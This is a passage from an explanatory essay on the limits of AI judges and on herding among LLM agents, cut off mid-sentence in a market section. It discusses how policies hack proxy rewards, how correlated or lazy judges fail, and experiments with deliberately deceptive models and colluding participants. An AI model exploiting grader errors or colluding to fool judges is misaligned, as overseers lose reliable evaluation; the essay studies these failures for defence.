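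Even if a judge's errors are light-tailed, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality when the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The judge makes no errors except on mediocre responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet for every response with a quality above 6, more than a million mediocre ones score above 6. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality approaches 0 as the score rises. The algebra gives a limit of 1, because the better mediocre responses need smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why real policies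 get worse when developers train them for too long against a reward model.

A judge that marks from 1 to 10 cannot make an enormous error, so a bounded scale removes the heavy tail from the distribution of errors. But once many responses get a 10, their scores can no longer be used to rank them. Kwa and colleagues add that a bound can itself be a mistake. If developers bounded the reward of a stock-trading agent, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

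### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

These results depend on assumptions about how errors are distributed. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is safe to optimize without such assumptions. By their definition, raising an unhackable proxy never lowers the true reward. If *J*(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, a proxy is therefore hackable when the set of policies under consideration contains two, π and π′, such that

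*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) and *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. Suppose the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a set of rooms with more points is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms but is worth less. A proxy that counts every room equally is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3).

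Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it scores 0.5 on the proxy that ignores the kitchen and is worth 1.5 to the owner. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes all those that can randomize, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each non-constant reward has one direction of steepest increase. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.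 The result still holds if the set includes only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets allow small changes in every direction. Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the theorem is relevant to them.

Unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward exist in a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this part of the proof by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. It also extended the impossibility result to agents that train inside a learned simulation of their environment. If the simulation is imperfect, there is almost always some change of policy that looks like an improvement in the simulation but is a loss in the real environment. Limiting the agent to a finite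 set of policies does not, in general, guarantee that such changes can be avoided.

Many researchers think the standard is too strict to be useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that it rules out nearly every proxy, including reasonable ones, and argues that a definition should instead say how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues largely agree. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to some complicated behaviour that would be excellent in reality. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give no credit for a solution to climate change, but this doesn't matter much because the robot is very unlikely to come across one during training.

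A guarantee is easier to prove for a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. The optimized policy therefore cannot beat the reference on the proxy while being worse under the true reward, but the proof does not cover the policies in between. The impossibility theorem is best read as a reason not to expect safety from the proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, and validating the trained policy before using it.

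### Panels of judges that share errors

An obvious way to reduce a judge's errors is to average several judges. Suppose *n* judges each have an error variance of *s*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*. We can split each judge's error into a shared part with variance *cs*² and a separate part with variance (1 − *c*)*s*². Averaging leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the separate part by *n*, so the variance of the average error is

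*s*²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

With ten judges and *c* = 0.5, the panel's error variance is 0.55*s*², or 55% of one judge's. Adding judges cannot bring it below 50% at this value of *c*, so a panel of any size has more error variance than a panel of two independent judges.

The next table combines this with selection. Quality and a single judge's error both have a variance of 1, as before.

| Judges | Variance of the average error | Expected quality at a score of 2 | Quality of the top scorer among 100 responses |
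|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Ten, *c* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.29 | 2.01 |
| A thousand, *c* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Ten, independent | 0.10 | 1.82 | 2.39 |

Adding a different kind of judge is far more useful than adding more of the same kind. Suppose a developer has ten judges with *c* = 0.5 and adds one whose errors are independent of theirs. If the new judge is as accurate as each of the others, the best weighted average has an error variance of 0.35. Even a new judge with twice the error variance of each of the others reduces it to 0.43. Adding 990 more judges of the original kind instead reduces it only to 0.50.

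A shared error is also hard to detect from the judges' scores alone. When two judges score the same response differently, the difference comes entirely from the separate parts of their errors. A response that all ten judges overrate by the same amount looks just like one that deserves its score. In the ten-judge example with *c* = 0.5, on average about 91% of the error in the winner's mean score is shared. A developer who asks a human to review only the responses that judges disagree about would therefore miss most of that error. The value of *c* for real AI judges has to be measured, as discussed later with the observations of deployed graders.

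### Paying judges for agreement

The models so far assume that judges have no incentives of their own. But a careful report takes effort or computing time, and developers also train AI judges with rewards. If no one knows the ground truth, the developer can only compare the judges with one another.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the peer-prediction method, which scores a judge's report by how well it predicts another judge's report. Suppose that 90% of products are good and that a judge who tests a product gets the right result 80% of the time. A judge whose test comes out bad should still think the product is probably good, because most products are, and should expect a 62% chance that another honest judge will report "good". If judges were paid simply for matching, this judge would do better to lie and report "good".

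In the peer-prediction method, the operator instead turns each report into a forecast of what another judge will report. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other judge has a 62% chance of reporting "good", and a report of "good" raises that chance to 78%. The operator then pays the logarithm of the probability forecast for the other judge's actual report. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a judge earns the most on average when the forecast matches the judge's belief. The judge with the bad test result believes the chance is 62%, so an honest report earns −0.67 on average and a lie earns −0.74. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive. The operator needs to know how common good products are and how accurate the tests are, but not whether this product is good.

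Honesty is the best choice if the other judges are honest. If the others all report "good" without testing anything, a judge does best by also reporting "good", and earns −0.24 each time. Honest judges average −0.56 and also have to test the product. Every judge is therefore better off in a second equilibrium, where the reports contain no information. The payment rule is more elaborate than the prize in Keynes's contest, but it has the same problem, because no part of the payment depends on the product itself.

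Later designs tried to make the honest equilibrium pay the most. One approach pays two judges based on how often their reports on the same item match, minus how often their reports on different items match. If everyone always says "good", the two rates are equal and the payment is zero.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a general weakness in such schemes. Judges can score higher by agreeing on an irrelevant feature than by assessing quality. The paper had in mind students who grade one another's essays and can all see at a glance how long each essay is. Suppose half of the essays are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If all the students call the long essays good, their reports always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If they read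 the essays and judge correctly 80% of the time, they match 68% of the time on the same essay and score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

Their proof covers any other payment scheme that uses only the judges' reports and is set without knowing in advance how those reports should be distributed. No such scheme can guarantee that honest reporting pays best. If it pays more for reports with one statistical pattern than for reports with another, length could have the better-paid pattern and quality the other. If it pays the same for both, judges save effort by reporting length. AI judges are, if anything, more exposed to this problem than students, because copies of one model would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer is long or sounds confident, and might agree less on whether it is right.

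### How many reports to check

Operators can usually obtain some ground truth by spending time or money. A teacher can grade a few of the essays, and a developer can pay an expert to check some of an AI judge's verdicts. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using these spot checks. In the plain scheme, the operator checks each report with probability *p*, pays for checked reports according to their agreement with the trusted answer, and pays a fixed amount for unchecked ones. In the combined scheme, unchecked reports earn a peer-prediction payment instead.

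Suppose that an honest report costs 1 in effort and that, when checked, it earns 10 more than a lazy one. In the plain scheme, honesty is worth the effort if 10*p* is at least 1, so the operator has to check 10% of reports. Now suppose that unchecked reports earn 5 when they agree with a peer's, that honest judges agree 80% of the time, and that lazy judges, who all use the same cheap signal, always agree. An unchecked report then earns 4 on average if everyone is honest and 5 if everyone is lazy. For honesty to pay as well as laziness,

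10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 1 = 5(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 2/11, or about 18%. The payment for agreement has nearly doubled the number of checks. The lazy equilibrium may also survive at that rate, although it no longer pays better. If a lone honest judge would agree with the lazy ones half the time, the operator would have to check 28% of reports to make that judge's effort worthwhile.

Gao and colleagues proved that the combined scheme never needs fewer checks than the plain one if, with no checks and no cost of effort, the lazy equilibrium exists and pays every judge at least as much as the honest one. They showed that this condition holds for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that could work without advance knowledge of the judges' signals, provided that all judges can see the same easily observed signal and that its values are equally common. For schemes that also ask judges to predict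 one another's reports, they needed a mild symmetry condition on the scoring rule. The plain scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do.

In the example, lazy judges gain an average of 1 per unchecked report because they agree more often. If honest judges gained 0.5 instead, the operator would have to check only about 5% of reports. The amount of checking needed therefore depends on whether lazy or honest judges agree more.

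In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the result depends heavily on its assumptions, such as a fixed payment for a checked report. If honesty earned 100 more instead of 10, the plain scheme would need to check only 1% of reports and the combined scheme about 2%. A developer could raise an AI judge's reward at no expense because it is just a number, although large rewards on rare checks would make training noisier. Xu and colleagues also point out that the theorem's condition more or less assumes that peer prediction is useless, so it is no surprise that adding it does not help. But they accept that signals that take little effort to obtain are common and that the criticism could be very strong. Their example is people who label language model responses and find it easier to judge whether a response sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

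A proposed measure called spot check equivalence rates any payment scheme on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of tasks that an ideal spot check would have to cover to work as well as the scheme, for example in motivating judges to make an effort. A value of 0.2 means the scheme works as well as an ideal spot check that compares 20% of the tasks with the ground truth.

Xu and colleagues estimated this measure in simulations with 50 judges and 500 tasks. Five judges worked on each task, and their accuracy was based on data from real crowd workers. The operator ranked the judges by score and paid them by rank. When all judges made a moderately high effort, simply paying for agreement worked better than checking 60% of the tasks, and several more sophisticated schemes worked slightly less well than checking half. The values were much lower when all judges made little effort, because each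 judge's score then depended on comparisons with noisy reports.

These figures are much more favourable to peer prediction than Gao and colleagues' result, mainly because the simulations treat lazy judges differently. A simulated judge who makes no effort reports at random, independently of the others, so laziness reduces agreement rather than increasing it as in Gao and colleagues' model. The simulations also assume that judges honestly report whatever they find. For a panel of AI judges built on similar models, shared signals that take little effort to observe seem the more realistic assumption, and I expect the true value of agreement to be well below the simulated one.

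An operator can use a few checks to influence many judges. In a design by de Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2015), which Gao and colleagues describe, the operator arranges the judges in a tree and checks only those at the top. Each judge below is rewarded for agreeing with judges in the layer above. If the judges at the top have good reason to be honest, so do those in the next layer, and so on down the tree. This removes the lazy equilibrium, but every judge has to know which layer it is in.

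### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which the study calls the expert although it may be very small, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, both with and without seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives

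log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

averaged over all pairs of participants and all experts. An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict what other models will write. The idea is that a participant who understands a problem can often help predict both the right answer and the mistakes that others will make. In practice, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which Qiu and colleagues present as the work of two students, before it makes its prediction.

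If all participants always wrote the same sentence, the expert would soon learn to expect it, and seeing it again would not help. The payment would then be about zero, which makes this simplest uninformative equilibrium unattractive.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage with 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. Four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, wrote the answers, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Training on the pairs restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training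 on scores from an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally improved as the gap widened. The researchers compare the expert to a juror. A witness's honesty makes more difference to a juror who has to rely on the witness than to one who can solve the case alone.

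The advantage of peer prediction varies. In one test, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.24 for scores from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation for peer prediction was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When one honest and one deceptive copy of a model answered the same question, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models.

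Two theorems support the method. The first shows that if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for any participant. The second allows their beliefs to differ within limits and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. Both theorems cover a single participant who considers deceiving while everyone else is honest, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that neither covers collusion.

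The theorems also assume that each participant has only one piece of private information, its own answer, which it can report or distort. This leaves out the low-effort signals that Gao and colleagues showed to be the main difficulty. If two participants share a misconception that the expert does not expect, one's wrong answer helps the expert predict the other's, and both earn a reward.

In an experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. In those runs, a deceptive participant would generally have scored higher by switching to honesty, even when most of the others were deceptive. So an individual participant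 can have an incentive to be honest even when the ranking of the whole group is unreliable.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method only rewards similarity to the majority. They used participants from three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and found the same general pattern. They also found it with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human preferences, without being instructed to deceive. These checks are useful, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards. The training pairs were also fixed in advance, so the policy could not generate new answers during training and learn which ones exploited the expert's errors. The experiment shows that the scores contained useful information about answers written before training, but not that they would stay accurate once a strong policy began to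 optimize for them.

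## Experiments with AI agents that see one another's choices

A cascade or a misleading popularity ranking forms only if agents give enough weight to earlier choices. In the mathematical models, that weight is an assumption, but experimenters can measure it. The best-known experiment of this kind used human participants.

### The Music Lab experiment

In the Music Lab study, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up parallel online markets that offered the same 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants listened to as many songs as they liked (fewer than four on average) and chose which ones to download. In one market, the independent world, they saw only the songs. In eight influence worlds, they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could watch the same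 competition eight times. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with the songs in a single column, where the influence worlds put the most downloaded songs at the top.

A song's share of downloads in the independent world, where people chose alone, served as a measure of its intrinsic appeal. This share is not quite a ground truth about musical quality, but it gives a baseline for the influence worlds. Showing download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially with the ranked list. An early lead could turn a song of fairly weak appeal into a winner.

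The distortion did not keep growing. Salganik and Watts reported in 2008 that songs with high appeal could eventually recover. In 2022 Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity moved back towards intrinsic appeal as downloads accumulated. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the independent ranking. The later half matched it more closely in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. In terms of the urn model, enough listeners judged the songs for themselves to move the shares back towards intrinsic appeal.

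### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues then ran the experiment on 13 language models. They used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked at the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Popularity could therefore affect both which lyrics an agent read and which of those songs it recommended.

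Each model had one independent world with 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds with 720 agents each. In eight of the influence worlds, the weak-influence worlds, agents saw the song titles in random order, each with its recommendation count. In the other eight, the strong-influence worlds, agents also saw the counts, and the titles were sorted by them. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

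The researchers measured how far each influence world moved from the independent one with the KL divergence

divergence = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the influence world and *qᵢ* is its share in the independent world. Their measure of unpredictability was the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same type. For self-correction, they used the same comparison of earlier and later halves as for people.

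Every model herded, and the average divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, diverged much less than the others, and GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

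The next table shows how well a song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predicted its final popularity under strong influence. The researchers compared the share among the first 30 agents with the share among all later ones. The capability score is from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results on coding, science and other tasks.

| Population | Reasoning model | Capability score | Correlation with independent world | Correlation of first 30 with later agents |
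|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 48 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 39 | 0.831 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 35 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 19 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 21 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 7 | 0.177 | 0.982 |
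| Gemma 3 12B | No | 6 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the other 690 reproduced it. Among people, early choices predicted the outcome better than intrinsic appeal only when the list was sorted by popularity. When influence was weak, the human outcome had a correlation of 0.32 with the first 30 participants' choices and 0.74 with the results from the independent world. Even then, every model except GPT-5 relied on early choices.

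The models' cascades did not reliably correct themselves. Under strong influence, the change between the two halves averaged close to zero, and its direction varied from world to world. Some of the changes among the best reasoning models may have been small because those populations had hardly strayed and had little to correct, but this cannot explain the small changes for Gemma 3 4B. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still come in a longer sequence. The urn model predicts such slow correction when few agents choose by quality.

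### How far the comparison with people holds

The human data came from a different task. People heard music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to try, and in the first experiment they saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that a matched human experiment is needed. They also note that each population consisted of copies of one model and that no agent was rewarded for accuracy.

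The ninefold figure may partly reflect how KL divergence is calculated. A song that rises to 10% of recommendations adds 0.16 to the divergence if it started at 2%, and 0.39 if it started at 0.2%. The models' independent choices were far more concentrated than people's, so more of their songs probably started with tiny shares. The unpredictability measure does not divide by the starting share, and it showed a much smaller gap between models and people.

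In the independent worlds, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most models chose about evenly from all positions. Some of the apparent herding among people under strong influence may therefore be a habit of starting at the top. If so, the experiment understates how much more the models responded to popularity itself than people did.

Following the counts may also have been reasonable. The agents had only titles to go on when choosing which four songs' lyrics to read, and a title reveals little about a lyric, so a count of earlier recommendations may well have been the best information they had. When the researchers let agents read 12 lyrics instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the differences between models remained. An agent choosing software from a long list is in a similar position if it can test only a few packages.

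### Populations that settle on an opinion they do not favour

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler choice between two opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels" and "cats" versus "dogs". In most runs, 50 copies of a model each held one of the two opinions. At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion.

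If *m* is the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, nearly all the models followed the same curve:

probability of choosing A = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias towards A. The same equation describes magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, the population can get stuck on the opinion the model does not favour.

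With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, so a population that starts evenly divided will usually settle on A. But an agent that sees everyone else supporting B chooses A only 4% of the time. If most agents start with B, the theory predicts that the population will stay at about 94% B. If the leaning is somewhat stronger, at *h* = 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 77% of the time, and the population returns to A from any starting point.

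By this calculation, populations of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 60% and GPT-5 mini on about 30%. De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by starting populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The theory correctly predicted which pairs the populations would recover on.

Temporary pressure can have the same effect as a bad start. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported one side to a population of 50, and the population kept the new opinion after they removed those agents. On renewable energy, where Gemma's leaning was strong, even 225 such agents could not produce a lasting change. For some other pairs, the theory predicts a tipping point of fewer than one added agent for every ten regular ones.

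These questions mostly have no right answer, so "misalignment" here means that a group departs from its own usual preference, not that it gets a fact wrong. The agents received no evidence except one another's opinions and had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum in the models that offered it. All five prompt wordings that the researchers tried produced majority-following, but some opinion pairs could get stuck under one wording and not under another.

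### Predicting a cascade from a single agent

Since the curve comes from questioning one agent at a time, a developer could in principle predict a group's behaviour before deploying the group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this with networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small open model, mistral:7b. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers first asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of sharers, then used the answers to predict how far each post would spread.

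The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post began to spread through most of the network, but only when they took into account how many accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, but one that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts that had shared a post usually overestimated how easily it would spread, though they underestimated this for one post on a sparse network.

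A test of a single agent is therefore informative if it reproduces what the agent will see in use. Reproducing those inputs is easier in this experiment than in most real systems, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers.

### Private evidence against other agents' answers

Unlike the agents in the cascade model, none of these agents had a private clue of known accuracy. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models that did, using medical, legal and investment cases with two possible answers. In each case, a model received one private clue and the answers of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how accurate each source was. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 means that a model counts a source exactly as much as it should according to probability theory.

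| Case | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With the legal weights, a typical second agent to choose would lean towards the first agent's answer even when its own clue pointed the other way, so a cascade could begin after a single choice. With the investment weights, one earlier answer would not outweigh the agent's own clue, but two matching answers would (2 × 0.71 = 1.42, against 0.85). The models gave almost the same weight to human and AI advisers.

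The legal result suggests that models defer most when everyone's evidence is poor. However, each level of accuracy used a different story, so the subject of the case may have caused part of the difference. The prompts also gave each adviser's accuracy when working alone, whereas an agent late in a real queue should do something harder and discount earlier answers that may be copies of one another.

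### Guessing games and network effects

Other experiments test whether models can predict what a group will do. In Nagel's two-thirds game, Kader and Lee asked each of six models for 100 answers and estimated how many steps ahead they reasoned. The average was 4.4 steps for OpenAI's o1, 4.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, and between 0.9 and 2.9 for the other four, including Google's reasoning model. When the researchers changed the multiplier to 4/3, which makes guesses rise, the estimate fell to about 1 for o1 and to 0 for the rest. Kader and Lee think the models had learned from texts in which the numbers almost always go down. If so, their apparent depth in the standard game may be partly recall. When the models played ten rounds and saw each round's average, five of the six ended close to the equilibrium in both versions.

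A player who reasons further ahead doesn't necessarily win, even against crowds that reason further than Nagel's players did. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) reports average first guesses of 25.5 and 22.1 in two newspaper contests with thousands of entrants. The winning targets were therefore about 17 and 15, and a player at Nagel's fourth level would still have guessed too low. Models may also misjudge how much people in a crowd differ. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Huang, Xie and colleagues tested 20 models on games and surveys with human data and found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how varied people's responses are.

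Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, had six AI agents play a game as scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. A scholar's payoff was a personal value, from 1 for the first scholar to 6 for the last, plus β for every person attending, minus the price. Here β is the value of company, whereas in De Marzo's equation it measures majority-following. The agents had to estimate the attendance in advance.

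Without any record of earlier rounds, the agents' estimates were scattered and hardly changed with the price. With a record of steadily rising prices, their estimates moved towards the correct number when β was 0.25, but not when it was 0.75. At a price of 5.99, Liu and colleagues expected one scholar to attend, but the agents expected about four. The researchers call this "AI optimism".

Under the payoff formula, the agents may instead have settled on one of several possible equilibria, as entrants in Keynes's contest can. If everyone expects four people, the scholar with a personal value of 3 gets 3 + 0.75 × 4 − 5.99 = 0.01 and attends, as do the three with higher values. The scholar with a value of 2 stays at home, so exactly four people come, as expected. Attendance of one, two or three would also be self-fulfilling at this price, whereas with β = 0.25 only an attendance of one is. But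 some of the agents' other estimates were plainly too high. In one condition they expected more than six people, when there were only six scholars.

### Whether more capable models solve the problem

The strongest evidence that more capable models might herd less comes from the Music Lab replication. Across the 13 models, the correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Unpredictability, relative to each model's independent world, also fell as capability rose. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve.

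However, most of the high-scoring models were also reasoning models, and 13 models are too few to separate the two. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have similar scores, but R1, the reasoning model, stayed much closer to its independent choices. But GPT-5 nano, which also reasons, herded more than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not reasoning in this experiment. Size alone didn't reliably help either. Gemma 3 27B strayed further from its independent choices than the 12-billion-parameter version.

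De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three families, including those two Gemma models. The larger model tended to follow the majority more closely in all three, but the difference was pronounced only in the Qwen2.5 family. Without time to reason, a larger model may respond more strongly to the list of opinions in its prompt.

In a position paper on AI committees that decide loan applications, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, consider 5,760 synthetic applications in turn. Each agent read the earlier decisions and the reasons for them. Agents running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With a 70-billion-parameter version, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

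The effect of role order is better evidence of copying than agreement alone, because four copies of a good model might reach the same decision independently. With the larger model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order, so at least a fifth of the applications must have had different outcomes under the two most extreme orders. Since the agents almost always agreed, all four must usually have switched sides on those applications, which suggests that they followed whoever spoke early.

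But in the same data, the larger model did better in two respects. Changing the order of the agents moved its approval rate by about 22 percentage points, compared with 59 for the 3-billion-parameter model. It also did better when the four agents worked separately and a judge model combined their decisions. In that setup it approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones, while the small model approved at least 95% of every group. When the larger model's agents worked in sequence, though, the later ones were almost useless as a check on the earlier ones.

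Other studies that Hashemi and colleagues review also disagree. Weng and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more independent of their peers, while Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger models agreed more with their users. The most useful result may come from Hussain and Nielbo (2026), who tested ways of reducing conformity in 23 models. Most methods that made a model better at resisting wrong peers also made it worse at learning from correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on exam questions whose answers a model could derive, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and factual recall questions. Greater capability is therefore likely to help most when an agent can check an answer itself, and much less when it has to rely on what others know.

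## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

In the experiments with songs and opinions, nobody rewarded the agents for being right. Markets do reward traders for being right, but usually about a price, which the other participants determine. In a laboratory market, a researcher can fix the fundamental value in advance and see whether the price stays near it.

### A price made of forecasts

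Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, built such a market for people. Six participants each advised a pension fund, and their only task was to forecast the price of one stock for 50 periods. The stock paid an average dividend of 3 per period and money in the bank earned 5%, so the fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. In each period the participants forecast the next period's price, and a computer then set the current price at

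price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points. The reward fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7.

If all six participants forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100 in every period, it is 103/1.05 = 98.1, so each forecast is off by only 1.9 and earns about 1,204 points. The belief nearly confirms itself. Another way to write the same equation is

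price = 95.2% of the average forecast + 4.8% of 60

The dividend moves the forecasts toward the fundamental value, but it closes less than a twentieth of the gap. In Morris and Shin's contest, this would correspond to a weight on agreement of about 0.95.

A participant who works out the fundamental value and reports it can earn nothing. If five people forecast 100 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 91.7, and the sixth person's error is far above 7. (The other five also earn nothing until they adjust, because they are now off by 8.3.)

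The price can move away from 60 even when every forecast is perfect, which economists call a rational bubble. Suppose the price is 70 and everyone expects the gap above 60 to grow by 5% per period. They forecast 70.5, and the equation gives a current price of 70. In the next period they forecast about 71.0, and the price is 70.5, as they expected. After 50 periods the price would be about 175, and every participant would have earned the maximum throughout.

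People's bubbles usually grew faster than that, because participants extrapolated. Suppose each of them forecasts the last known price plus *g* times the last change. If *x* is the gap between the price and 60, then

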